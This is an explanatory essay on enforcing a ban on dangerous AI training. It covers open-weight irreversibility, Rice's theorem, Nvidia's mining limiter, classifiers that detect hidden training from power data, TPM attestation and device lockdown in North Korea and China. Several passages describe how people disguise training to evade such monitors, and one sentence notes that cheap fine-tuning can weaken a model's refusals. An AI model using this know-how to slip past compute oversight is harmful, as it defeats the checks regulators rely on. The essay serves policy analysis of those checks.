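Chips eventually break, but people can keep copying a model's weights to new drives without loss. Barnett considers the spread of AI hardware difficult to reverse and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, though they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. If thousands of people had downloaded the weights, the authorities would have no list of who had them.

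By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues do not think governments could stop people from running these models, and their proposed treaty would not require governments to try. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A also includes no effort to find existing open-weight models.

The treaty would instead forbid using more than 10^23 operations to post-train older models. Sixteen unmonitored H100s running at half their peak speed in the 8-bit format would need about ten weeks to reach that limit, so the rule makes large changes slow. Many useful changes, such as weakening a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions, take far less compute.

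Old models can also become more capable without any change to their weights. Scher and colleagues note that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on an important test, and they would have the treaty's technical staff watch for this. If the staff found that a published model had become dangerous this way, they could lower the limits for future training, but the copies already on people's drives would still work.

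## Whether a computer can run everything except forbidden AI

A government that wanted to avoid searching people's homes might hope for a computer that runs every program except those that develop forbidden AI. Owners could still play games, edit films and write their own software without registering their machines or having them inspected. The theory of computation explains why such a computer is hard to build, and the limits of that difficulty.

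### Why one computer can imitate any other

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. Different tables make machines for different jobs, such as adding numbers or sorting names. Turing showed that a single "universal machine" can do the work of all the others. It reads another machine's table from the tape as data and follows the rules in it. A modern processor does much the same with the program in its memory.

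A processor can imitate any other computer, given enough memory and time, as long as it can store numbers, change them and choose its next instruction according to a stored value. Manufacturers often put a general-purpose processor into a printer, television or games console because this is cheaper than designing a special circuit for each product. The software then limits what the product does, so anyone who can replace the software can use the product as an ordinary computer.

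Removing an instruction from the processor would not help either. A chip without an instruction for multiplying decimal numbers can still multiply them using simpler steps on whole numbers, but more slowly.

### Rice's theorem

The government could instead ask for a checker that examines each new program before it runs and blocks those that would train a neural network. Turing's work also limits what such a checker can do. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If a halting checker were always correct, someone could write a program that applies the checker to its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect halting checker exists.

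In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs compute. Let f_p be the function that program p computes, which is defined on exactly the inputs for which p stops. Let S be any set containing some, but not all, of the functions that programs can compute. Rice's theorem is that no program can correctly decide, for every p, whether f_p is in S.

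The proof turns such a decider into a solution of the halting problem. Assume that the function with no output for any input lies outside S. (If it lies inside, the same argument works for the functions outside S.) Choose a program q whose function is in S. To find out whether some program h stops on input x, build a new program r that takes an input y and does the following:

1. Run h on x and ignore the result.
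2. Run q on y and output the result.

If h stops on x, r computes the same function as q, which is in S. If h never stops on x, r never reaches the second step and has no output for any input, so its function is outside S. The decider's answer about r would therefore show whether h stops on x, which Turing proved no program can determine in every case.

For an AI ban, S could contain the functions that turn a dataset into the weights of a neural network fitted to it. Some programs compute such a function and others do not, so the theorem applies. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and train a network if it finds one. A checker would have to settle the conjecture to tell whether the program will ever train anything.

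The theorem concerns what a program computes, not how. A program could output weights that its author stored in it, without any training. Whether a program ever carries out a training step is a slightly different question, but the same construction shows that no checker can always answer it. The halting problem is unsolvable even for simple programs that only count up and down, so h can be a program that does no training itself.

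### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. A checker could still be right about nearly all the programs people write, as antivirus software usually is. It could easily recognize the standard software libraries that most AI developers use. However, someone with a reason to hide would write an unusual program, so the checker would be wrong most often about programs written by the people a ban most needs to stop.

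A list of approved programs avoids the theorem. The device only has to compare each program with the list, and whoever keeps the list can reject anything they don't understand. But owners cannot run a program they have just written. Software that runs other software is also a problem. A web browser runs code from every site its user visits, and a programming language that accepted only approved instructions would be of little use. A strict list would have to exclude such tools or restrict how much computing they can do.

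The theorem also depends on programs that might run forever, whereas a ban concerns finite amounts of computing. A monitor can find out whether a program uses more than 10^22 operations for training within a year by watching it for that year. It could also intervene much earlier. Copying a song takes a few seconds, but a large training run takes weeks or months, and a half-trained model is usually much less capable than a finished one. Watching a running program is therefore more useful against AI training than against piracy, provided that the monitor can recognize training.

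A chip that can in principle run any program may still be too slow to matter. With enough storage attached, a washing machine's controller that performs a million operations per second could carry out a training run of 10^24 operations, but it would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

Plan A's redesigned consumer chips rely on this last limit, and some research supports the idea. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) argue that regulators could write rules that lead chipmakers to design gaming chips with inherently limited AI performance. They studied running language models, so their result applies only indirectly to training.

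The slowdown would have to be large to last. If a redesign makes training s times slower, better methods make up for it in log(s) / log(g) years, where g is again the yearly gain from those methods. If g is 3, halving the speed delays training by about seven and a half months, and a hundredfold cut delays it by a little over four years. If g is 10, the hundredfold cut delays it by two years.

Removing the AI circuits from gaming cards would cut their training speed by far less than a hundredfold. On the RTX 5090, the ordinary circuits that draw images can perform about 10^14 operations per second, half the card's peak speed for training. Chip designers would have to restrict something that AI needs more than games do. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) reports simulations in which limits on a chip's memory system slowed language models by up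 to 80% and most other tasks far less. The simulations covered running models, not training them.

### Doctorow's war on general-purpose computing

The best-known argument against trying to build a computer that runs everything except forbidden programs comes from *The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011), a talk given at a hackers' congress in Berlin. Doctorow compared computers with wheels. Lawmakers can ban hands-free phones from cars, and a car without one is still a car. But nobody would ask for a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers, because nobody knows how to make one. Doctorow argued that a computer is much more like the wheel, although lawmakers tend to treat programs as features that a manufacturer can leave out, like the phone in the car.

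Doctorow concluded that a company asked for a computer that won't run a certain program will deliver a general-purpose computer with extra software. That software detects and blocks the forbidden program, and keeps the owner from finding or removing the software itself. Doctorow's *The battle for Ring Zero* restated the point in 2022 as a distinction between a computer that is unable to run a program and one that is able to but has been programmed not to. The second kind is designed to treat its owner as a potential attacker, and whoever controls the hidden software can use it for other purposes.

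The argument grew out of the fights over copy protection. Early software companies put deliberate defects on their floppy disks or required buyers to plug in a hardware key. Honest customers could not make working backups, while pirates removed the checks and shared the cracked copies. In the 1990s, media companies hoped to sell limited rights, such as permission to watch a film for 24 hours. They could encrypt the film, but the player on the customer's computer had to decrypt it, so they also had to stop customers from saving the decrypted film, finding the key inside the player, or telling anyone else how to do either. A 1996 World Intellectual Property Organization treaty led to laws against these acts. Doctorow observed that copying only became easier afterwards, and that each failed rule prompted another meant to fix it.

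In the most extreme example, about six million Sony music CDs secretly installed a program that blocked attempts to read the music files and hid itself by making the operating system misreport what was running. Public anger forced Sony to recall the discs in 2005. The episode supports Doctorow's view of where such attempts lead, but it also suggests that people may reject hidden supervision once they learn of it. So does the fate of the Stop Online Piracy Act, an American bill that Doctorow feared was about to pass but that Congress shelved in January 2012.

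In an essay based on the talk, Doctorow (2012) predicted that more powerful interests than the entertainment industry would eventually ask for the same thing. One of his examples was a radio controlled by software, which can change from a baby monitor into an air traffic transmitter when its owner loads a different program. American regulators had already asked whether such radios should be locked to approved software. Doctorow expected some future programs to frighten even him, but he thought banning them would fail and leave people with spyware on their computers.

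A list of approved programs and a monitor that watches programs as they run both fit Doctorow's description well, since the machine underneath can still run everything. A chip that is slow at training is different, because its owner can examine and delete any program on it, and nothing on the machine works against the owner. Copyright holders never had this option, because playing a song and copying it both take so little computing that any useful computer can do them. AI training still takes a great deal, so for now a government could make a computer that is good at most things and poor at training. But this would do little to stop people from running a model that someone else has trained, and such a model could spread as easily as a single unlocked copy of a film.

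EFF-Austin, a digital-rights group in Texas, replied to the talk with *Not a war on computing*. It argued that nobody is at war with fast, adaptable processors, because the technology industry could not function without them. The group expected heavy computing to move from laptops to cloud data centers. AI training has largely done so, which makes a narrow ban easier, but people still run capable models on gaming cards at home.

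### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 Nvidia tried to sell a graphics card that ran one kind of program slowly and everything else well. People were buying up gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant earning coins by performing long calculations. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the software driver of its new RTX 3060 would detect specific features of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about 50%. It also launched separate cards for miners.

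ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reported that the limiter slowed only Ethereum's algorithm and similar ones, so owners could still mine other currencies at full speed. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, a company spokesman described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its built-in firmware that would prevent anyone from removing the limit. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021) was skeptical from the start. It compared the limiter to copy protection, which has a poor long-term record, and noted that one successful break would let every card's owner remove the limit.

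The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25. The next month, some owners were mining Ethereum at full speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. In May, Nvidia restored the limit on the card, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Wuebbling announced at the same time, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would also have the limit. Cards already sold did not change. The second attempt lasted longer, but by May 2022 miners could run these later cards at full speed too. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit no longer served a purpose.

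A limiter on AI training would be harder to build than one on Ethereum mining in one respect, because training takes many forms and researchers keep inventing new ones. Ethereum mining used a single published algorithm, which miners could not change without producing worthless results. On the other hand, Nvidia only wanted to make its cards less attractive to miners, and no law punished people who removed the limit. A government could demand a better design and prosecute people who got around it. It would still have to keep the limiter working for many years, and Nvidia's best version lasted only about a year.

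### Telling AI training from other work

A monitor has to recognize AI training before it can stop it. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues cited classifiers that were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, but nobody in those tests was trying to hide what they were running. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari therefore considered the method ready only for cooperative operators. Ansari added that electricity use alone could not separate AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study gave the rate of false alarms. Three papers published later in 2026 supplied much of the missing evidence.

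*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings Nvidia chips already produce once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of them reveals the data or the model. Training shows up in these readings because adjusting the weights takes about twice as much computing as producing the output, so training on a text uses roughly three times as much energy as reading it. The classifier was 98.2% accurate across nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics card to the newest data-center models, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

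Training was harder to detect when it was disguised. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing ways to hide training and improving the classifier in response. Against the hardest disguises, which it had not seen before, the classifier was right only 43 to 87% of the time. Training spread over several chips was much easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, so the method is more promising for inspecting data centers than for monitoring single gaming cards. The results assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors controls of this kind, but the paper reports the classifier's failures in detail, and the code for its test workloads is public.

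Inspectors who do not trust the chip's own readings can measure its electricity supply from outside. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Updates to the model's weights were especially easy to recognize. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. A classifier prepared for disguises in general caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88% of the time, but adding a rule designed for that disguise raised this to at least 98%. All the recordings come from one chip, and the method requires attaching a probe to the hardware.

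A meter for a whole building would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of metering still exposed at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small tests, training with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. However, the power data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. The method would probably work less well on a home computer, because a single card doesn't pause to exchange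 results with other chips.

Error rates that are tolerable in data centers become a serious problem in homes. Suppose that a hundred million people own graphics cards and one in ten thousand is secretly training a forbidden model. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else would produce about 3 million false alarms and 9,900 correct ones. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it would flag about ten innocent owners for each guilty one. Longer observation would remove some of these errors, but not those caused by hobbies that consistently resemble training. Many of the people correctly caught training a model would also be acting legally, because the proposed treaty does not restrict small training runs.

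After a long search, Schneider-Joseph concluded that there is probably no method that singles out only the very risky uses of AI chips, and believes that the history of computing offers no meaningful precedent for such a method. The classifiers of 2026 partly solve the problem, since they can recognize training without looking at anyone's data. But a model that reads X-rays and a model that designs pathogens may draw power in exactly the same way while they train. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look at the data, the code or the finished model, which is the intrusion Schneider-Joseph hoped to avoid.

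## Locked startup and remote attestation

A list of approved programs is useless if a computer's owner can replace the software that enforces it. Locked startup, which PC makers call secure boot, stops a device from loading altered software. Remote attestation lets altered software load but reports the change to any remote party that asks. Engineers developed both largely to defend against viruses and intruders, and most new phones support them.

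### Checking signatures at startup

Locked startup depends on a pair of keys. The manufacturer keeps a private key secret and builds the matching public key into the chip, where nobody can change it. To approve a program, the manufacturer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact program, but only the holder of the private key can create the signature.

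When the owner switches the device on, the processor first runs a tiny program permanently stored in the chip. This program checks the signature on the boot loader, the software that starts the operating system. The boot loader then checks the operating system, which may go on to check every app. If a signature is missing or wrong, the device stops. In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson (2003) traces the idea for modern machines to a 1997 paper by Bill Arbaugh, Dave Farber and Jonathan Smith.

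On most PCs, the chain of startup checks ends with the operating system, and owners can usually turn the checks off. Once loaded, Windows and Linux will run any training program the owner installs, so this kind of locked startup does nothing to enforce an AI ban. On an iPhone, the checks extend to apps.

### Measuring what has started

Remote attestation usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that Windows 11 requires. The TPM contains registers that start at a fixed value, such as zero, each time the computer restarts. Before one stage of startup hands over to the next, it computes the next stage's hash, called a measurement, and sends it to the TPM. The TPM then updates a register by the rule

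new value = hash(old value, measurement)

*YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, calls this operation "Extend". Software can only add another measurement to the register, not replace its contents with a chosen value.

In a toy version, measurements are small numbers, and the new value is the remainder when 10 × old value + measurement is divided by 97. Suppose someone alters the boot loader slightly, which changes its measurement from 17 to 18.

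| Stage | Original measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Boot loader | 17 | 49 | 18 | 50 |
| Operating system | 88 | 93 | 88 | 6 |

The final value is 6 instead of 93, although the firmware and operating system are unchanged. The altered boot loader cannot change its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran, but it could still report a false measurement of the operating system. In the toy version, reporting 78 instead of 88 would bring the register back to 93. Real TPMs prevent this by using a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. The best known way to find a false measurement that would work is to try about 2^256 of them.

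The distant party now needs a trustworthy copy of the register's value. As in a location check on an AI chip, it sends the device a fresh random number, which the TPM signs together with that value. Without the random number, the owner could save a report from when the machine ran approved software and resend it later. IETF's *Nonce Extension for CMP/EST* (2024) notes that the random number requires an extra exchange of messages.

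IETF's *RFC 9334* divides the remaining work between two roles. A verifier appraises the report, and a "relying party", such as a bank, uses the result to decide whether to deal with the device. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which, according to IETF's *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), come from whoever is responsible for the software, often the manufacturer. The device also sends a log of its individual measurements. Without the log, a verifier that approved 50 firmware versions, 20 boot loaders and 100 operating systems would need 100,000 reference values, one for each combination. With the log it needs only 170, because it can check each entry separately, then recompute the register's final value from the log and confirm that it matches the report.

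A correct report proves which software started, but not that the software is safe or what its user is doing with it. A gaming PC with a standard copy of Windows would produce the same startup report whether its owner was playing a game or training a model. For an AI ban, the approved list could therefore include only operating systems that block forbidden training, or that measure and report every program they start.

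### What an anonymous report hides

If a chip signed every report with the same key, banks, shops and websites could compare the reports and track the device across their services. The first solution was an intermediary that confirmed the chip was genuine and certified a new key for it. But a verifier could still identify the device if the intermediary colluded with the verifier or let its records leak.

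Version 1.2 of the TPM standard added direct anonymous attestation, which removes the need to trust an intermediary in this way. Each chip holds a secret number f, which an issuer certifies without learning it. The verifier's name, and perhaps the date, determine a number B. The chip then computes

N = B^f

using a form of arithmetic in which nobody can practically work out f from N. It also proves that the f in this calculation is a certified one, without revealing f or the certificate. Two reports with the same B have the same N, so the verifier can tell that they came from one chip. Reports with different values of B cannot be linked. A website that changes B every day can recognize a device until midnight but not the next morning.

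The scheme also allows some defense against stolen secrets. A large number of reports with the same N suggests that someone has copied a chip's secret to many machines. Once a stolen f is public, verifiers can calculate B^f and reject any report that matches.

Anonymous attestation hides which chip made a report, but not what software is running, the owner's internet address or the name on the owner's bank account. A government could use it to deny services to unapproved computers without building a register of everyone's machines, but not to find the owners of those computers. Anonymous attestation is also easy to get wrong. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, reports severe shortcomings in TPM 2.0's interfaces for anonymous attestation, including incorrect published security proofs.

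### The dispute of 2002 and 2003

Intel, Microsoft and other companies began promoting these chips for ordinary PCs around 2000, under the name "trusted computing". In his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman renamed it "treacherous computing" because he expected it to make computers systematically disobey their owners. He imagined an employee who receives an illegal order by email and forwards it to a reporter, whose computer will not display it. He also feared that a company or government could instruct every computer to stop showing a particular document.

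Stallman's essay *What Does It Mean for Your Computer to Be Loyal?* proposes that users must be able to replace any software that someone else can replace. A phone that accepts updates only from its manufacturer would fail this test, but a chip that is just slow at training AI would pass.

Anderson published the first version of his critique, *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions*, in June 2002. He was most concerned about whoever ran the system, which he compared to making everyone use the same bank or lawyer. He expected censorship to arrive gradually. The police would first obtain an order to delete an image of child abuse, then people suing for libel or copyright infringement would ask for the same power, and eventually a dictator's secret police could erase everything a dissident had written.

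The companies pointed out that owners could switch the chip off. Anderson answered that owners who did so would lose access to protected files and perhaps to their bank accounts, and that the consequences of refusing might be intolerable by 2008. He also saw a commercial motive, because a law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients would need permission from each of them before it could move to a rival word processor. Senator Fritz Hollings meanwhile tried to make the technology compulsory in consumer electronics, but his bill failed.

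Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, defended the chip on security grounds in reply to an early version of Anderson's text. Safford worked at IBM Research and had tested a computer with the chip. He wrote that it only responded to requests and could not control or block any program. He also wrote that the specification did not contain the lists of approved hardware and revoked serial numbers that critics described. According to Safford, the chip protected its owner's private keys, because viruses cannot copy a key that never leaves the hardware. It could also "seal" a file so that it opened only while the registers held the right values, so the file would stay closed if a virus had altered the operating system. Safford compared the critics to governments that wanted to ban encryption because terrorists might use it.

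Safford was right about the chip, and by August 2003 Anderson was also describing it as a passive monitor. The comparison with encryption is less convincing, because encryption helps people keep information from others, while attestation also lets others demand information from them. The critics were mostly worried about what companies would build on top of the chip, and its specification could not determine that.

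Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, took a middle position in *Trusted Computing* (2003). He accepted that the new hardware had real security benefits and noted that a PC without special supporting software would still run anything, but he objected to the design of attestation. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, but customers set other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Reliable attestation would end such workarounds, and Schoen argued that owners would then face great pressure to send reports that were voluntary only in name.

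His solution, "Owner Override", would let someone sitting at the computer make the chip sign a report describing whatever software the owner chose. A virus could not do this, so a bank could still discover changes that the owner did not know about. An employer that owned its staff's computers would also keep control of them. But attestation could no longer stop people from cheating in online games or falsifying calculations they ran for someone else. Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, published in *Linux Journal*, reported that the companies had so far resisted the idea.

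Stanford CIS (2003), a post from the law school's Center for Internet and Society, compared the override with a law regulating misuse of the reports. Its author could not choose between them, but guessed that lawyers would prefer the law and technologists the override.

Owner Override would make attestation useless for enforcing an AI ban, because the owner is the person the ban is meant to stop. A law against misuse of attestation could coexist with a ban, for example by letting an AI regulator demand reports while forbidding shops and websites to do so. Owners would then depend on future governments to keep that law.

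### Checks on phones, games and websites

In a 2015 postscript to his essay, Stallman wrote that the TPM had failed completely at enforcing copy protection and that the chips then on sale were not dangerous. By 2022 he had changed his mind because TPM 2.0 supported remote attestation, and he called the threat "terrifyingly real".

Attestation is most advanced on phones. An Android banking app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether the phone runs a Google-certified version of Android, and the bank can refuse service if it doesn't. Stallman notes that this already stops some banking apps from working on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android focused on privacy and security. GrapheneOS has its own locked startup, so in this case the check tests for approval rather than safety. Apple offers app developers a similar service.

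In 2025, the published plans for the European Union's age-verification app included Google's and Apple's checks. Users of alternative Android systems objected that a public service would depend on the approval of two American companies.

Makers of competitive games use the technology to combat cheating, as Schoen predicted. Since 2021, Riot Games has required Valorant players on Windows 11 to enable TPM 2.0 and secure boot. In 2025, Activision required both for PC players of Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 and added a check by a remote server.

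Websites have mostly remained free of such checks. In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a site ask for a signed statement about a visitor's browser and device. They hoped to detect bots and fake clicks on advertisements. They considered having browsers withhold the statement at random from some visits, to keep sites from excluding everyone without one. Rival browser makers and digital-rights groups still attacked the plan as a way to lock out unapproved browsers, and Google dropped it that November in favor of a narrower tool for media inside Android apps. Apple had introduced a more limited system in 2022, which uses anonymous tokens to spare visitors the puzzles that sites use to detect bots.

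Anderson's date of 2008 was wrong for PCs, whose owners can still refuse attestation in 2026 and lose little by refusing unless they play certain games. Refusing is harder on a phone if a bank offers some services only through its app. Remote deletion turned out not to need attestation. In 2009, after a dispute over rights, Amazon erased customers' copies of George Orwell's *1984* from their Kindles using only its ordinary control of the device.

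### How an AI ban could use attestation

Attestation works best where the owner needs something from the party that demands the report. For example, a regulator could make a data center's license depend on regular reports about the software its AI servers start, and inspectors could watch the hardware. People with physical access to the hardware have repeatedly defeated attestation, and Safford wrote that the early chips were never designed to resist physical attacks by their owners. A report from a guarded building therefore deserves more trust than one from a private home.

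A government could also act through the services that small developers use. Cloud companies and sites that host models or programming tools could refuse computers that do not run an approved operating system. In a stricter version, internet providers would refuse to connect such computers at all. According to Stallman, there were already proposals in 2002 for American laws that would have barred old computers from the internet.

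These measures have no effect on a computer that needs nothing from outside. The gaming card discussed earlier could complete a training run of 2.5 × 10^21 operations in a year. For a model of suitable size, that run would need about 90 billion tokens of text, which take up less than 400 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive. Once the text and the training program are on the machine, its owner can disconnect it from the network. Running a model that someone has already downloaded is even easier. The same person could keep an approved laptop for banking and email, and the laptop's reports would not reveal the other computer.

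To close this gap, a government would have to make locked startup compulsory, so that computers refused unapproved software even when offline. It could also give every device a license that expires, like those proposed for data-center chips, so that an offline machine would eventually stop working. Hospitals and factories that deliberately keep computers off the internet would need exemptions or another way to renew. Such a system would also be an attractive target. In 2003 Anderson imagined an American president with one button that launches missiles at China and another that turns off all of China's PCs, and wondered which the Chinese would fear more.

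Neither locked startup nor remote attestation would cover most computers already in use. Manufacturers cannot build a new key into a chip they have already sold, and owners could decline an update that removed the option to turn off secure boot.

Some supporters of a ban would apply the lock only to AI chips that cost more than about $1,000. They argue that hardly anyone would notice, since iPhones and game consoles already run only signed programs and most people are content with them. Critics reply that no law requires those locks, and that anyone who dislikes them can buy an ordinary PC. The $1,000 limit would leave ordinary processors open, so people could still write and run their own software on them. Losing free use of the fastest chips is a far smaller loss than the end of the general-purpose computer. But the limit would already cover the best gaming cards, and it would have to fall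 as cheaper chips became powerful enough for the banned AI work.

Games, film-editing tools and scientific software all send their own programs to the graphics chip, so someone would also have to decide which of these programs to sign. If developers could get signatures automatically, people training forbidden models would get them too. If officials reviewed each program, owners could not run what they had just written, which is the usual drawback of an approved list.

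### North Korea's computers, tablets and phones

North Korea comes closest to full device lockdown, and outside researchers have analyzed several of its products. Its state-built desktop system, Red Star OS, is a version of Linux, and a copy of version 3.0 leaked in December 2014. According to SecurityWeek, it checks important system files at startup and while the computer runs. *Exploring North Korea's Surveillance Technology* (Grunow and Schiess, 2017) found that it also marks media files to identify the computer, so that officials who seize a copy can trace the people who passed it on. But the system is less strict than its reputation, because users could install their own software and the marks were easy to remove.

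The Woolim tablet, also spelled Ullim, is much more restrictive. A Chinese company made the hardware, and North Korean engineers modified its Android software. Insinuator's *Woolim* (2016), the analysts' own account, describes a tablet with no built-in Wi-Fi or Bluetooth that installs only apps on a fixed list, which includes Angry Birds. The tablet opens a file only if the government has signed it with its private key or the tablet itself has signed it. The tablet signs files created on it, such as photographs and office documents, and includes an encrypted device identifier in the signature.

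A friend with the same model therefore cannot open a letter written on the tablet. Apps need the government's signature and a place on the list. According to 38 North's *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2017), the tablet restarts if someone replaces a core system file, and it takes a screenshot whenever the user opens an app. Users can view these screenshots but not delete them. Florian Grunow, one of the analysts, said he would have designed the controls on media the same way.

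Most of this works without remote attestation. The tablet enforces the rules itself, even offline, and officials check it by hand during random inspections. The North Korean state also controls both the network and the software on every phone before it is sold, an advantage that a coalition enforcing an AI ban would lack.

Even so, North Korea took years to tighten its controls. Its first smartphones had no signature checks. *Project Reveal*, by Williams and Schiess, reports that the authorities pushed users to install an update that added them between 2012 and 2014. At first individual apps made the checks, and some people got around them by opening files in the web browser. Later phones moved the checks deeper into the operating system. The government also disabled Wi-Fi on phones in 2014, after people had apparently used an embassy's open network to reach the internet. Wi-Fi returned four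 years later on a network in Pyongyang that requires an approved device, a SIM card and a password.

Two North Korean escapees told Williams and Schiess about a small group of users who disabled the controls on phones, sometimes only to clear a phone's memory so that it would sell for more secondhand. A phone released in 2019 no longer allowed the type of connection these users had relied on. A 2020 law forbids installing a "phone manipulation program" and fines people whose phones lack the state's blocking software.

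North Korea's phone market has grown despite the lockdown. 38 North's *The Big Expansion of North Korea’s Cellular Sector* (2026) counts at least 24 brands of phone, all apparently made in China, and cites 6.35 million mobile subscriptions in 2024. The phones still reject any app or outside content without the government's signature. Owners get most new apps by taking their phones to one of hundreds of "IT Exchange Centers". They can use the phones for payments, shopping, games and state-approved films, so a locked device can be useful enough for people to want one.

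For an AI ban, however, desktop computers matter more than phones because they are more likely to be able to train a model. The version of Red Star OS that researchers examined let its users install what they liked. North Korea could allow this because it was mainly trying to keep out foreign films and news, and few of its citizens had powerful computers. A government that feared a forbidden training run would have to put its strictest controls on the machines that programmers, engineers and scientists use to write software.

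## Control of software distribution in China

China relies much less on locking devices than North Korea does. A desktop computer bought in Shanghai will usually run whatever its owner installs, but the state controls many of the channels that distribute software. App stores, phone makers, network operators and AI companies must refuse to carry software that lacks the required paperwork. This approach would appeal to a government enforcing an AI ban because supervising thousands of companies is much easier than supervising a billion devices and requires no new chips.

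### Filing apps with the government

In June 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued a rule that holds app stores accountable for illegal content in the apps they offer (Reuters, 2023). In the summer of 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued Notice No. 105, which forbids anyone to provide an internet information service through an app without first filing the app with the authorities (Global Law Office, 2023). Existing apps had until the end of March 2024 to file, and inspections were due from April to June (Ma, 2023, *Notice reemphasizes importance of apps filing in accordance with Chinese law*).

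The notice works mainly through intermediaries. It bars app stores from distributing an unfiled app, phone makers from preinstalling it, and network providers from connecting it, according to Mondaq. An app must also display its filing number, and its owner risks a fine of 5,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $700 to $7,000) for leaving it out. The messaging service WeChat applied the rule to the small programs that run inside it, Bangkok Post reported.

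These rules are poorly suited to preventing unauthorized AI development because they concern online services. A program that trains a model on a disconnected desktop computer does not obviously provide an internet information service. Owners of Windows and Linux computers can also install programs from any website they can reach or from a friend's memory stick.

### Apple's removals

iPhones are easier to control, because their owners in China can install ordinary apps only from Apple's App Store. In 2017 Apple removed hundreds of VPN apps from the Chinese store, as Lin recalls in *Apple removed 517 apps from its Chinese App Store*. A virtual private network (VPN) is an encrypted connection to a computer elsewhere, through which a user can reach sites that the national filters block. Apple later told two American senators that it had removed 674 such apps that year.

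Apple's published counts begin with the second half of 2018. The table combines figures from Lin, South China Morning Post and heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report* with those in Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*.

| Period | Apps removed in mainland China | Games among them |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2018 | 517 | – |
| January to June 2019 | 288 | – |
| 2023 | 1,285 | 1,067 |
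| 2024 | 1,307 | 1,131 |
| 2025 | 196 | – |

Most of these removals had little to do with politics. In 2018 they mainly concerned gambling and pornography, and in 2024 most were games without the required Chinese license. The steep fall in 2025 is weak evidence that control has loosened, because the recent counts cover only apps that Apple removed at a government's demand. They leave out apps that Apple rejected beforehand, and since late 2023 it has asked developers for proof of filing before accepting a new app for the Chinese store.

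When a country demands that Apple remove an app, Apple removes it only from that country's store. A Chinese user with an account registered abroad can often still download it, which takes some trouble but little technical skill.

### The same chokepoint in the United States

Other governments also restrict software through Apple's app store. Apple removed 1,213 apps in Russia in 2025, up from 171 the year before. In the United States it counted 39 removals, all of apps made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. An act of Congress had barred Apple from distributing them, and Apple restored them in February 2025 after an executive order.

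The American count does not include ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of immigration officers. Apple removed it on October 2, 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the removal that day, arguing that the app put officers at risk. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, replied that reporting officers' locations is protected speech, and sued the government that December.

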